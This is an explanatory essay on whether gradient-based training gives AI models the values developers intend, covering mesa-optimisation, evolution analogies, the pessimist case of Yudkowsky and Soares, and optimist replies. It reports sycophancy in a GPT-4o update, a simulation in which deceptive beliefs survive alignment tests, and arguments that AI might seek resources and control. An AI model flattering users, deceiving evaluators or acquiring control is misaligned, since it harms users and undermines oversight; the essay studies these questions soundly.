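# Black-box optimisation and how far to trust the values it gives AI systems

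## How training gives a model values that nobody wrote down

Black-box optimisation searches for good solutions by trying candidates and scoring them, without a formula that connects the score to a candidate's parts. In debates about artificial intelligence, people now use the phrase more broadly to express a worry about how companies make systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and no engineer writes out its behaviour rule by rule. The developers keep whatever numbers result and want the system to have good values. But if they judge the search only by its results, it is unclear how confident anyone can be about what values the finished system has.

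### Gradient descent

The core of such a system is a large language model (LLM), in effect a very long formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word. The formula's adjustable numbers are its parameters, collectively written θ. Developers choose a loss, L(θ), which measures how badly the model does on its training data, and then tune θ to make the loss small. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, sees no conceptual difference between this and fitting a straight line through data points.

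The tuning method is gradient descent, which repeats one step a great many times:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry measures how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and the minus sign points the step toward lower loss.

Suppose a toy model has a single parameter θ and the loss L(θ) = (θ − 3)². At θ = 0 the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the update moves θ to 0.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. More steps bring θ closer to 3. In a real model, each step updates billions of parameters at once, usually using a small random batch of data. For a small enough step, the loss changes by about −η‖∇L(θ)‖², so it falls unless every slope is already zero.

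The loss depends on the model's outputs and contains no term for the reasons behind them. Good outputs on the training data guarantee little by themselves, because a model can memorise its examples, as Hanada warns. Developers hold back separate test data to check for this.

### From predicting text to acting as an assistant

Pretraining comes first. The model learns to predict each next word in an enormous collection of documents. For a text x₁, …, x_T the loss is

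L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the word that actually followed. Apart from selecting the text, developers mostly do not try to instil values at this point. Values get in anyway. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a theory put forward by the company that makes Claude, starts from the observation that accurate prediction of human writing requires simulating the people in it. A pretrained model can therefore already play a great many characters, with a great many outlooks.

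Developers deliberately try to shape a model's character in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they keep the loss above but train on examples of the answers they want. In preference training, someone compares two answers and the update makes the better one more probable relative to the worse; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common version. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer y a reward R(y), and developers adjust θ to raise the average reward, J(θ) = E[R(y)]. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human ratings, or from a simple check, such as whether code passes its tests.

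Anthropic describes post-training as refining one character, the Assistant, from among those the model learned in pretraining. The company says it is confident that this is an important part of what happens, but less confident that it is all that happens. Post-training might also give a model goals of its own, beyond those of any character, and the amount of post-training grew substantially during 2025.

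The choice of training method can matter as much as the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took three pretrained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained them on survey questions that divide two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. On the questions that training had covered, the models' answers ended up more lopsided than the data. The researchers then tried to undo the lean in one model. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix removed the lean, whatever the starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on an even mix left the model close to where it began, and from some starting points the training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore the balance with any mix. The result is narrow,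 because these "values" are multiple-choice answers from fairly small models, but a developer could not have predicted the outcome from the opinions in the final batch of data alone.

### Natural selection as a search

Natural selection is the search that people most often compare with training. It requires three things: variation (organisms differ from one another), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents, because parents pass on copies of their genes), and differential reproduction (some variants leave more descendants than others). When all three are present, the more successful variants spread.

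This has an update rule too. Suppose carriers of a gene variant leave 1 + s offspring for every one that other organisms leave, and the variant's current share of the population is p. In the simplest case its share in the next generation is

p(1 + s) / (1 + sp)

A gene variant at 50 percent with a ten percent advantage (s = 0.1) rises to about 52.4 percent in one generation. In evolution, the counterpart of low loss is inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in getting its genes passed on, including the copies its relatives carry.

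In evolution by natural selection, mutations arise regardless of whether they would help, and the only information that shapes the next generation is which organisms reproduced and how much. Unlike evolution, gradient descent computes a slope for each parameter to determine which way to move it.

### Three meanings of "black box"

In the strict sense, black-box optimisation is a search in which the searcher can evaluate the objective but has no access to its formula or gradients. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026), a paper on using LLMs for this kind of search, gives this standard definition. Evolutionary algorithms, which copy natural selection in software, are among the classical methods. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) treats "gradient-free" and "black-box" as synonyms, and adds that such methods typically get worse as the number of quantities to adjust grows.

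By this definition natural selection is a black-box search and gradient descent is not. There are exceptions at the edges. *SecP-Tuning* itself applies gradient-free search to the prompt that goes into a language model, and *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) uses an evolutionary method for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is a mixed case. Its basic update follows

∇J(θ) = E[R(y) ∇log p_θ(y)]

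so developers have the slope of each answer's probability with respect to every parameter, while the reward enters only as a number. The gradient runs through the model and stops at the judge. Nobody can differentiate a human rater.

People also call a system a black box when they do not understand how it works inside. In this sense the term describes the trained model, and training it with gradient descent does not make its workings understood. A developer can print out every parameter and still be unable to explain why the model gave one answer rather than another.

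The loosest sense of "black-box", and the one most relevant to values, concerns how the training target is specified. Gradient descent can be a black-box method in this sense even though it has full access to the parameters. Developers specify what they want through behaviour: examples to imitate, pairs of answers to rank and outputs to score. They cannot write "be honest for its own sake" into the loss. A model that values honesty for its own sake and one that is honest only because honesty is useful get the same loss if they give the same answers throughout training.

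Much of the public argument confuses these meanings. In 2023 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published an essay, *AI is easy to control*, which called AI systems "white boxes". A hostile response, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), objected that having a model's weights (its parameters) is far from understanding what happens in them. Pope replied in the comments that the essay had made a different claim, that white-box optimisation controls a system better than black-box optimisation does, even when the person running it has no idea how the system works. White-box optimisation changes a system's parameters directly, based on their computed effect on the loss.

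Developers can adjust a model's weights, but what the weights do is mostly unexplained, so the model can be called both a “white box” and a “black box”. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, proposed that everyone drop the two terms. Neither fact about the weights settles whether developers can control a model's values by finely adjusting its weights according to a score for its behaviour.

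### What a model's values are, and how to measure them

Here, a model's values are the stable tendencies that explain its choices across many situations, including ones absent from its training. A model can have values in this sense without having feelings or a mind.

Philosophers disagree about how much more the word requires. Some attribute goals to anything whose behaviour the attribution helps to predict, even a thermostat "trying" to keep a room warm. Others require the system to represent the goal internally. A more practical problem, raised in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), is that researchers don't know which drives, if any, to attribute to language models. With a person, an observer can usually assume some wants and work out the person's beliefs from there.

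The simplest way to measure a model's values is to ask about them. Researchers call the principles a model endorses in reply to general questions its stated preferences, and the pattern in its choices in concrete cases its revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows this distinction from economics. The two often differ, and by how much depends on the form of the question. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, once by abstract comparison and once through moral dilemmas. When both tests forced a choice, the two rankings for one large Llama model had a correlation of about 0.2. Letting the model answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions raised that to about 0.7. Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation for many models to around zero or below, because they so often declined to pick.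 Some of the values that a forced-choice survey records may therefore only reflect the requirement to choose.

Choices themselves are better evidence, at least for prediction. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages, with each option rated low, medium or high on four attributes such as safety and efficacy. They then fitted a simple equation to the choices:

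log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is A's advantage on attribute f, and β_f is the weight that the model's past choices imply for that attribute. On new problems, the equation predicted the choice 80.4 percent of the time, but the attribute that the models named as decisive matched the one the equation identified only 61.0 percent of the time. The fitted weights could be wrong, so the mismatch does not prove that the models misreported their reasons. Still, it makes a model's account of its reasons weak evidence about what drove the choice.

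Another problem with choices is that a chatbot's decision in a written dilemma is just more text, like anything else it says. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that systems which take real actions, such as coding agents, may be better subjects for this reason.

The remaining option is to look inside the model. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, recorded which of two tasks a model chose to do, over thousands of tasks, and found a direction in its internal activity that predicted the choices. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, readings along this direction had a correlation of about 0.87 with preferences on tasks that weren't used to find it. The direction also influenced the choices, since pushing the activity one way along it on one task and the opposite way on the other moved the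 chance of picking the first from about 1 percent to about 99 percent.

In the same study, the direction normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but the order reversed when the prompt told the model to play an evil character. So the measurement reflects what the current character favours, and the researchers found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences underneath all the characters. *BACH-V* (2026) also reports distinct internal representations for different value concepts, which influence the decisions of the models tested, but a model can have a representation of honesty without caring much about it.

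Researchers can also detect what a model is about to do. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a coding model working through a list of small tasks and located 122 components that carry the next step before the model starts writing it. Three tokens (word fragments) ahead, a description decoded from those components matched the coming operation at least 90 percent of the time. Copying their output into a program in a different language usually triggered the same operation there. When the researchers cut those 122 components off from the task description, the model could still mostly do the step, and its performance dropped sharply only when they cut off 250. A model may therefore hold a goal in more places than a probe has found. The steps were also spelled out in the prompt and lasted about a line of code, which makes them very different from a value that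 persists across situations.

### Inner misalignment

The vocabulary for systems that end up with the wrong goals comes largely from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in the bottle, because a person searched for a shape that would, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything itself.

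Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls it the base optimiser. Usually it produces a network that, like the bottle cap, does its job without searching. It could also produce a network that runs a search of its own, because searching can be a good way to score well. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, using *mesa* as the opposite of *meta* to mean a level below. The network has its own objective, the mesa-objective, which the programmers never wrote down. It is whatever objective led to good performance in training once it was inside the network.

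The loss may fail to capture what the developers intended, which is the outer alignment problem. The inner alignment problem is that the mesa-objective, the objective the system acquired in training, may differ from the loss. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door was red might have learned to seek red things. After training, the system acts on the mesa-objective rather than the loss, so a difference that was invisible in training can show up in new circumstances.

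Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an illustration. To a first approximation, evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, and it produced brains that plan and pursue goals. But people rarely care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but add in a footnote that they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

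People now often use "inner misalignment" more broadly than Hubinger and colleagues did, for any trained system that pursues something other than its training objective, whether or not it runs an explicit search. The broader use is more convenient because it is hard to tell whether a given network searches internally. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. In 2019 they were certain that existing systems did not contain dangerous mesa-optimisers, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes its work as "still only speculative" in its conclusion. The paper shows that training can produce inner misalignment but does not estimate how often it does.

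Pessimists hold that a search which checks only behaviour can settle on many different inner goals, so nobody can be confident of the values it produces. Some of their critics reply that natural selection was a cruder search than anything in machine learning, yet it successfully produced humans. Belrose and Pope think evolution is weak evidence for either side. They are optimistic because, they argue, gradient descent gives developers far more control than evolution had.

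## The case that training cannot be trusted to give the values intended

The best-known version of the pessimists' argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. Yudkowsky set out much of it in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. In 2025 he and Soares restated it for a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", covers this part of the argument, and an online supplement extends it.

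Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training selects for behaviour, whatever the motives behind it.
2. Many different motives would produce the same good behaviour during training.
3. The search finds the motives that are easiest to reach, and those are usually proxies, which merely went along with the intended goal.
4. Proxies separate from the intended goal once a mind gains understanding and options.
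5. The final values are therefore not the ones the developers intended, and nobody can forecast them in detail.

### What the loss leaves undecided

In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe what developers get from training as "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer". They add that the optimiser works by trial and error. That description fits natural selection better than gradient descent, which calculates the direction of every step. The premise still holds, because the loss depends only on the model's outputs. According to *AGI Ruin*, developers can apply a loss to outward behaviour, but they have no general method for giving a model a particular inner property or verifying that it has one.

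Yudkowsky argues that a model with a false belief about the world will sooner or later make a wrong prediction, which will raise the loss, and gradient descent will then correct the belief. But an unintended goal doesn't raise the loss as long as it leads to the right behaviour on the training examples. He infers that as AI systems improve, their abilities will carry over to new situations better than their good behaviour will. Soares has called the moment when this happens the "sharp left turn".

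Even if two motives produce the same loss, training may not be equally likely to produce each of them. The outcome then depends on other features of the search, and some writers have tried to work out the odds by counting the possible goals. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on a claim about which goals are easiest for the search to find, and they argue for it from biology.

### Squirrels, sugar and contraception

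Squirrels hide nuts when food is plentiful and eat them in winter. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a squirrel could in principle do this as part of a plan to survive, mate and pass on its genes, but it would need a brain that understands winter, food, mating and how they are connected. The ancestors of squirrels had to get through the winter long before any such brain existed. A slight instinct to bury nuts helped a little and a stronger one helped more, so selection built up a compulsion that requires no understanding. The compulsion doesn't work very well. The few studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70 percent of the nuts they hide, mostly, it seems, because they forget where they put them.

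The squirrel example supports the premise that search finds whatever is easiest to reach. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent likewise favours "whatever mechanisms are easiest to cause immediately-more-useful behavior". But the instinct was easy to reach because squirrels had no concept of the real goal, and language models learn in a different order. By the time developers start rewarding a model for being helpful, pretraining has already exposed it to an enormous amount of writing about help, harm and what people want. The intended goal might then be about as easy to reach as a crude substitute. Yudkowsky and Soares's case does not depend entirely on the parallel. They think it fairly likely that a superintelligence would pass through a stage with many shallow drives and keep some of them, but they offer this as one example of how things could go wrong.

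The human taste for sugar supports the same premise and adds the next one, that proxies diverge from their targets. To make people want nutrition itself, selection would have needed genes for a concept of health, for knowledge of which foods are healthy, and for connecting both to appetite. Connecting the taste of sugar to pleasure was much simpler. In the ancestral environment, sweetness correlated with nutrition, and nutrition with reproductive success, so the taste was a proxy for a proxy. Each additional step weakens the correlation. If sweetness had a correlation of 0.8 with nutrition, and nutrition 0.8 with reproductive success, and no other path connected them, sweetness would correlate with reproductive success at only 0.64.

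Then people learned to refine sugar. The tastiest foods are now bad for people, and somebody who ate nothing else would find it harder to have children. The craving has changed little, but technology has changed what it leads people to do. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes how people eat, despite their cravings. This qualifies the argument, because a mind with a bad proxy can also have other motives that limit the proxy's effect.

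Contraception is the clearest case of a desire separating from the result that natural selection favoured. Sexual desire reliably led to children while people had few ways to prevent pregnancy. Yudkowsky stresses the timing in *AGI Ruin*. Farming, which began tens of thousands of years into the history of modern humans, did not break the connection. Contraception came much later, in a burst of technology far too fast for natural selection to respond to. The example is about people's motives, not the success of the species, so it does not conflict with critics' reply that a species of eight billion is hardly an evolutionary failure. Many people understand what natural selection favoured in their ancestors and use contraception anyway. Learning what process shaped a desire does not replace the desire with the process's objective. For the same reason, Yudkowsky and Soares are not reassured by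 the idea that a smarter AI would better understand what its developers meant.

To support the claim that nobody can forecast the result in detail, the book describes an imaginary alien who studies human evolution from outside. The alien works out that people will crave dense sources of energy and predicts that their favourite food will be bear fat with honey and flakes of salt, but it never thinks of ice cream. One reader later cooked the dish, in a write-up titled *And it was surprisingly good*, so the alien was right about the kinds of taste people like even though it got their favourite food wrong. In *The Standard Analogy*, an invented debate between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist similarly argues that alien observers could have foreseen that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than about the frequency of their genes. These examples support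 the premise as Yudkowsky and Soares word it, because it only rules out forecasts in detail. Whether a forecast of the broad outline would be good enough depends on how much harm the missing details could do.

All of this assumes that lessons from natural selection carry over to training. Yudkowsky defends this assumption by arguing that human evolution is the only known case of an outer search producing a general intelligence, and that anyone who dismisses it because gradient descent differs in some respect is ignoring the one relevant observation. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, goes further in *AI is found, not designed*. People often ask her why anyone would program an AI to be dangerous, and she answers that nobody programs the AI's mind. Engineers design a search through the possible settings of a network's parameters, most of which would not work as a mind,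 and keep the best settings it finds. She calls natural selection "basically the same process", a local search that climbs toward higher reproductive success. For details, she refers readers to Oly Sourbut's work on when the two searches give the same results.

Elmore's description supports the claim that developers select for performance and then keep whatever they find. It gives much weaker support to the claim about proxies, because the same optimisation method can be used to pursue different objectives, and AI developers determine much of the objective when they choose the data and the rewards. Elmore concludes only that people who find minds in this way do not thereby know what those minds are capable of.

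### Flattery as a learned proxy

Yudkowsky and Soares do have an example from AI. Chatbots tend to agree with users, praise them and take their side regardless of the merits, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers want models to help people, but according to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, the training data do not clearly separate helping a person from getting the person to say it helped, and current models have in practice learned the latter. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the result as something like a basic drive, comparable to the squirrel's, and say it goes badly wrong when the user is at risk of psychosis.

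The best-documented case is the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that reached all users on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Among several changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, which a user quoted on the company's forum under the heading *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

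OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. By Sunday 27 April, the company had seen how the model behaved in use and decided to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

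A trial that measures whether users like a model will not reveal that the model has become sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gives experimental evidence that users can approve of a model that does not benefit them. Participants who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic model rated its answers as higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. *Science* published a later version in 2026, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports its figures. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than other people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic conversation reduced people's willingness to apologise or repair the relationship by up to 28 percent.

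There is also a mathematical account of how a small bias in ratings can grow. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward is a second model's prediction of human ratings. In the ideal case, training turns the starting model's probability for each answer, π₀(y), into

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β r(y))

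where r(y) is the predicted rating and β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees 30 percent of the time, and every answer that agrees earns 0.5 more reward than every answer that corrects the user. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5β). At β = 2 the model agrees about 54 percent of the time, and at β = 4 about 76 percent. In the general case, sycophancy rises exactly when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high reward. When Shapira and colleagues tested reward models, they found such gaps to be common, and the gaps shifted behaviour in every set-up they considered.

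The formula also implies that a starting model that never agreed with false beliefs would never learn to, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. The training that Shapira and colleagues describe can only amplify a tendency that is already present, so the model's state beforehand matters. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured that state in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. On a test of whether the model protects the user's self-image, all three models' sycophancy scores rose by 27 to 35 percentage points during supervised fine-tuning, when they imitated example answers. Preference training afterwards changed the scores by at most four points. Across nine combinations of model and test, preference training increased sycophancy in only four, by an average of 4.2 points.

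The training stages are hard to compare, and on a test of whether models cave in on factual questions, scores fell during supervised fine-tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a study of 13 model versions, attributes some of the conflict between earlier findings to measurement. A model may change its answer because the user's claim had a large effect on it or because it only weakly favoured its original answer, and later training affects the second far more than the first. Yang and colleagues' models were also much smaller than GPT-4o and were trained differently. Even so, much of the flattery in their models appeared during training on examples, so the simple story that people rewarded flattery and the model learned to flatter looks at best incomplete.

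The flattery case is good evidence for the first two premises. OpenAI selected for behaviour, its measures did not distinguish a helpful model from an ingratiating one, and it released the ingratiating one. The case is weaker evidence that search drifts toward easy proxies even when the target is right, because OpenAI had put user approval into the reward. A model that seeks approval has learned part of what OpenAI trained it on, so this was mostly a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the target itself was wrong. The case better fits a separate warning in *AGI Ruin* that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors" and that a model that learns perfectly from their ratings learns the errors too.

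Yudkowsky and Soares also say that theory had predicted flattery for decades. If so, this kind of proxy was foreseeable, and OpenAI could have caught it before release with a suitable test. The company has since said that it is adding such a test.

### A simulation of selection by alignment tests

Companies also select among whole models, by releasing and building on the ones that test well. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates that process over many generations. Each "model" in the simulation is a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has a signal, which is how good it makes the model look on an alignment test, and a true value, which is how much good it does in the world. A model's fitness is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions bring up, and fitter models leave more copies in the next generation. True value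 has no effect on reproduction. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

The crucial setting is ρ, the correlation between signal and true value. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

which gives 25 percent when the test is unrelated to true value (ρ = 0), about 10 percent when ρ = 0.8, and none when ρ = 1. Eicher ran each setting 50 times. With ρ = 0, selection raised the deceptive share to 34.7 percent on average, and with ρ = 1 it stayed at zero. Stronger selection made the populations settle sooner but hardly changed where they settled.

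In a second version, beliefs came from three clusters. A benign cluster had an average signal and an average true value of 0.7, a neutral cluster was low on both, and a deceptive cluster had a signal of 0.7 but a true value of −0.7. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 percent of the beliefs at the start, 31.8 percent of beliefs were deceptive at the end. When it supplied 50 percent, 55.3 percent were. The rise from 10 to 31.8 percent may overstate the effect of selection, because the first figure counts only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the second counts all beliefs that met the definition of deceptive. Some neutral beliefs probably met that definition before selection began, because their cluster is so close to zero.

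Eicher's assumptions produce most of these results directly. If reproduction depends only on the signal, and the benign and deceptive clusters have the same average signal, selection can remove the neutral beliefs but cannot separate the other two clusters. When the three clusters started out roughly equal, the average true value fell to about zero because the surviving beliefs at 0.7 and −0.7 cancel out. Eicher put the deceptive cluster in by hand and trained no real models. The simulation therefore shows what follows if tests cannot distinguish good motives from bad ones, but provides no evidence about how often training produces bad motives that pass the tests.

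The last set of runs is more informative because it compares remedies. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value when used alone. Evaluators who steadily improved at detecting true value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' test scores also fell. Combining the two measures and adding random mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value with no significant loss in test scores. But the evaluators' improvement is again an assumption. Eicher raised the correlation between signal and true value as the runs went on, and how to do that with real models remains unsolved.

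### From "we cannot be confident" to "almost certainly bad"

People use "pessimism" for two different conclusions. The weaker one is that good behaviour in training does not justify confidence in a model's values. This requires little more than the first two premises and the fact that we have no reliable way to inspect motives directly. The GPT-4o update is a small example. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the much stronger view that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods will almost certainly have bad values, and that people will die as a side effect of its pursuit of them.

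Being unable to predict which values training will produce is not enough reason to expect bad ones. If nearly every ticket in a lottery wins something good, someone who cannot tell which prize their ticket will win still has no reason to expect a bad result. To expect bad values from training, one must also assume that acceptable values are a tiny share of those it might produce, and that training does not favour them.

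The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* supposes that a survivable future requires 100 bits of information about what the AI should want. A random draw would then succeed about once in 10³⁰ tries. Ten bits of successful steering would improve the odds a thousandfold, but only to about one in 10²⁷. The optimist suspects that less precision is needed. She suggests that a plausible reconstruction of a lost Shakespeare play might keep much of the original's value without matching it line by line. The 100 bits are hypothetical, and neither character derives a figure.

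Yudkowsky sets an unusually low bar in arguing that the target is narrow. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept a powerful AGI that had less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks even this is out of reach, for two reasons. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so an AI will not become kind merely by becoming more intelligent. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an AI reasons to seek the same things, such as resources, control and protection from interference. A goal that has nothing to do with people could then be as dangerous as a hostile one, since people use resources and can interfere.

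How far instrumental convergence applies depends on which proxies a model acquires. An AI that wants as much of something as possible always has a use for more resources, but a drive that can be satisfied, as hunger can, gives it much less reason to take over the world. The squirrel comparison suggests that a model would acquire a jumble of drives. The lethal outcome requires at least one of them to be open-ended and strong enough to govern what the AI does.

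Yudkowsky writes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months, so he does not claim that the problem is insoluble. His forecast is about present methods, used under time pressure, on a system that could kill everyone if the first serious attempt went wrong. By contrast, OpenAI could learn from its flattering model and withdraw it within days because the model had no way to prevent this.

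## The case that evolution succeeded with humans

Yudkowsky and Soares treat human evolution as a warning. Other writers find the same history encouraging, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is that natural selection favoured organisms that reproduced, and humans have reproduced very successfully, so the search produced what it selected for. The second is that most people are reasonably decent, so a search like natural selection tends to make decent minds. Neither reason follows from the other; rats also reproduce very successfully, but that is not evidence that they have good character.

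### Cannell's argument from human numbers

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, makes the fullest case based on reproduction. He treats natural selection as the outer search and the human brain as the mesa-optimiser, the inner searcher with an objective of its own. He takes the outer objective to be, roughly, the number of copies of the genes that define humans. Humans became far more numerous than any other great ape, and Cannell puts their score on this objective above 10,000, where a typical great ape species scores 1. He argues that if inner misalignment usually ended in disaster, human intelligence should have been a disaster for those genes, because clever apes would have pursued their own ends, lost interest in having children and died out.

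He gives the argument a more formal shape in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written debate with a pseudonymous critic called TekhneMakre. Let B measure how well a state of the world satisfies human brains, and let E measure how well it serves human genes. For about ten thousand years, people have been changing the world to suit B. If W₀ is the world at the start and W_T is the world now, then

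W_T = opt(W₀, B), and yet E(W_T) is large

where "opt" stands for everything people did to get what they wanted. Brains and genes may have different objectives, but so far the pursuit of one has served the other. For Cannell, that settles how much the difference mattered.

Cannell also appeals to the historical record. If intelligence regularly turned species away from reproducing, the Earth should hold traces of those species, like ruined cities built by elephants or dinosaurs, but he knows of none.

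Cannell thinks evolution succeeded because human reproduction never depended on a single motive. People have sexual desire, but many also want children for their own sake, care about their relatives and think about their family line. He calls this "defense in depth". Each drive fails in many people, but that hardly matters as long as enough people have enough of the others. A few people pursue reproduction deliberately, such as men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, and the genes behind that behaviour would spread if the other drives began to fail widely. He thinks Soares makes an engineer's mistake in complaining that people don't consciously aim at genetic fitness. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so an animal that tried to work out how each action would affect its genes would do worse than one with a good set of proxies.

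Cannell applies this to AI by comparing the process of genetic evolution, which produced a population of brains, with the technology industry, which will produce a population of AI systems. A population can serve the outer objective well even when nearly every member misses it, because the errors point in different directions. He accepts that the comparison fails if one system takes over the world, which he likens to a medieval person acquiring powerful magic. He gives a 50 to 90 percent chance that the world this person made would score reasonably well on genetic fitness, but adds that this would still be a scenario with a high risk of doom. This is a large concession, because much of the pessimists' fear is about a single system that nobody can stop. Cannell's reassurance therefore depends heavily on his view, argued elsewhere, that this is unlikely.

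### What natural selection was selecting for

Cannell's argument depends on evolution having an objective by which to judge humans. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, is similarly optimistic but denies that there was any single objective. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that the trait itself is the target of selection.

He gives the example of a breeder who likes pale moths. Suppose that of 100 moths, 36 carry two pale copies of a colour gene, 48 carry one pale and one dark, and 16 carry two dark, so that 60 percent of the copies are pale. The breeder lets all the moths with two pale copies breed, three quarters of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark. The pale variant's share rises to 67.5 percent. If every breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each original pale copy leaves 45 copies on average, and each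 dark one leaves 32.5. These numbers are the variants' fitnesses. They measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was trying to produce fitness.

The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. Pale peppered moths were common in England until soot darkened the cities. Dark moths then replaced them, and the pale ones came back when the air got cleaner. Sotala therefore asks which traits selection favoured in human ancestors. His list includes wanting sex, wanting children and wanting to look after them, and people still have all of these desires. People have also long weighed children against other things. Foragers, who have to carry their young from camp to camp, have long kept their families smaller than farmers do. On this view, humans have largely kept the desires selection gave them, and an AI trained consistently toward one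 goal might keep that goal even more reliably.

One reply is that the birds, unlike the breeder, had no preference for any colour. Dark moths spread in sooty cities because they survived better there, and pale moths came back for the same reason, so the reason for their spread stayed constant while the colours changed. Another reply, more damaging to Sotala's optimism, is that an unchanged drive can produce completely new behaviour. People have always feared death and cared about others, but smallpox was the first disease they eradicated. An observer who had seen only their earlier behaviour would not have foreseen this.

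In discussion, Sotala accepted the pessimists' point that a drive can outlast the effects that made selection favour it. He rejected the further claim that human history shows drives will depart so far from their original purpose that it becomes unrecognisable. He is right that human history doesn't show this, but a list of drives that have persisted is weak evidence about how large future departures will be.

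Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, instead broadens the target. She suggests that natural selection in its widest sense favours whatever exists and goes on existing, including genes, catchy ideas, and rocks that have come to rest at the bottom of a mountain. By that measure, humans may be doing astonishingly well because they have some chance of spreading to other stars, although Grace also sees a large chance that they will wreck everything first.

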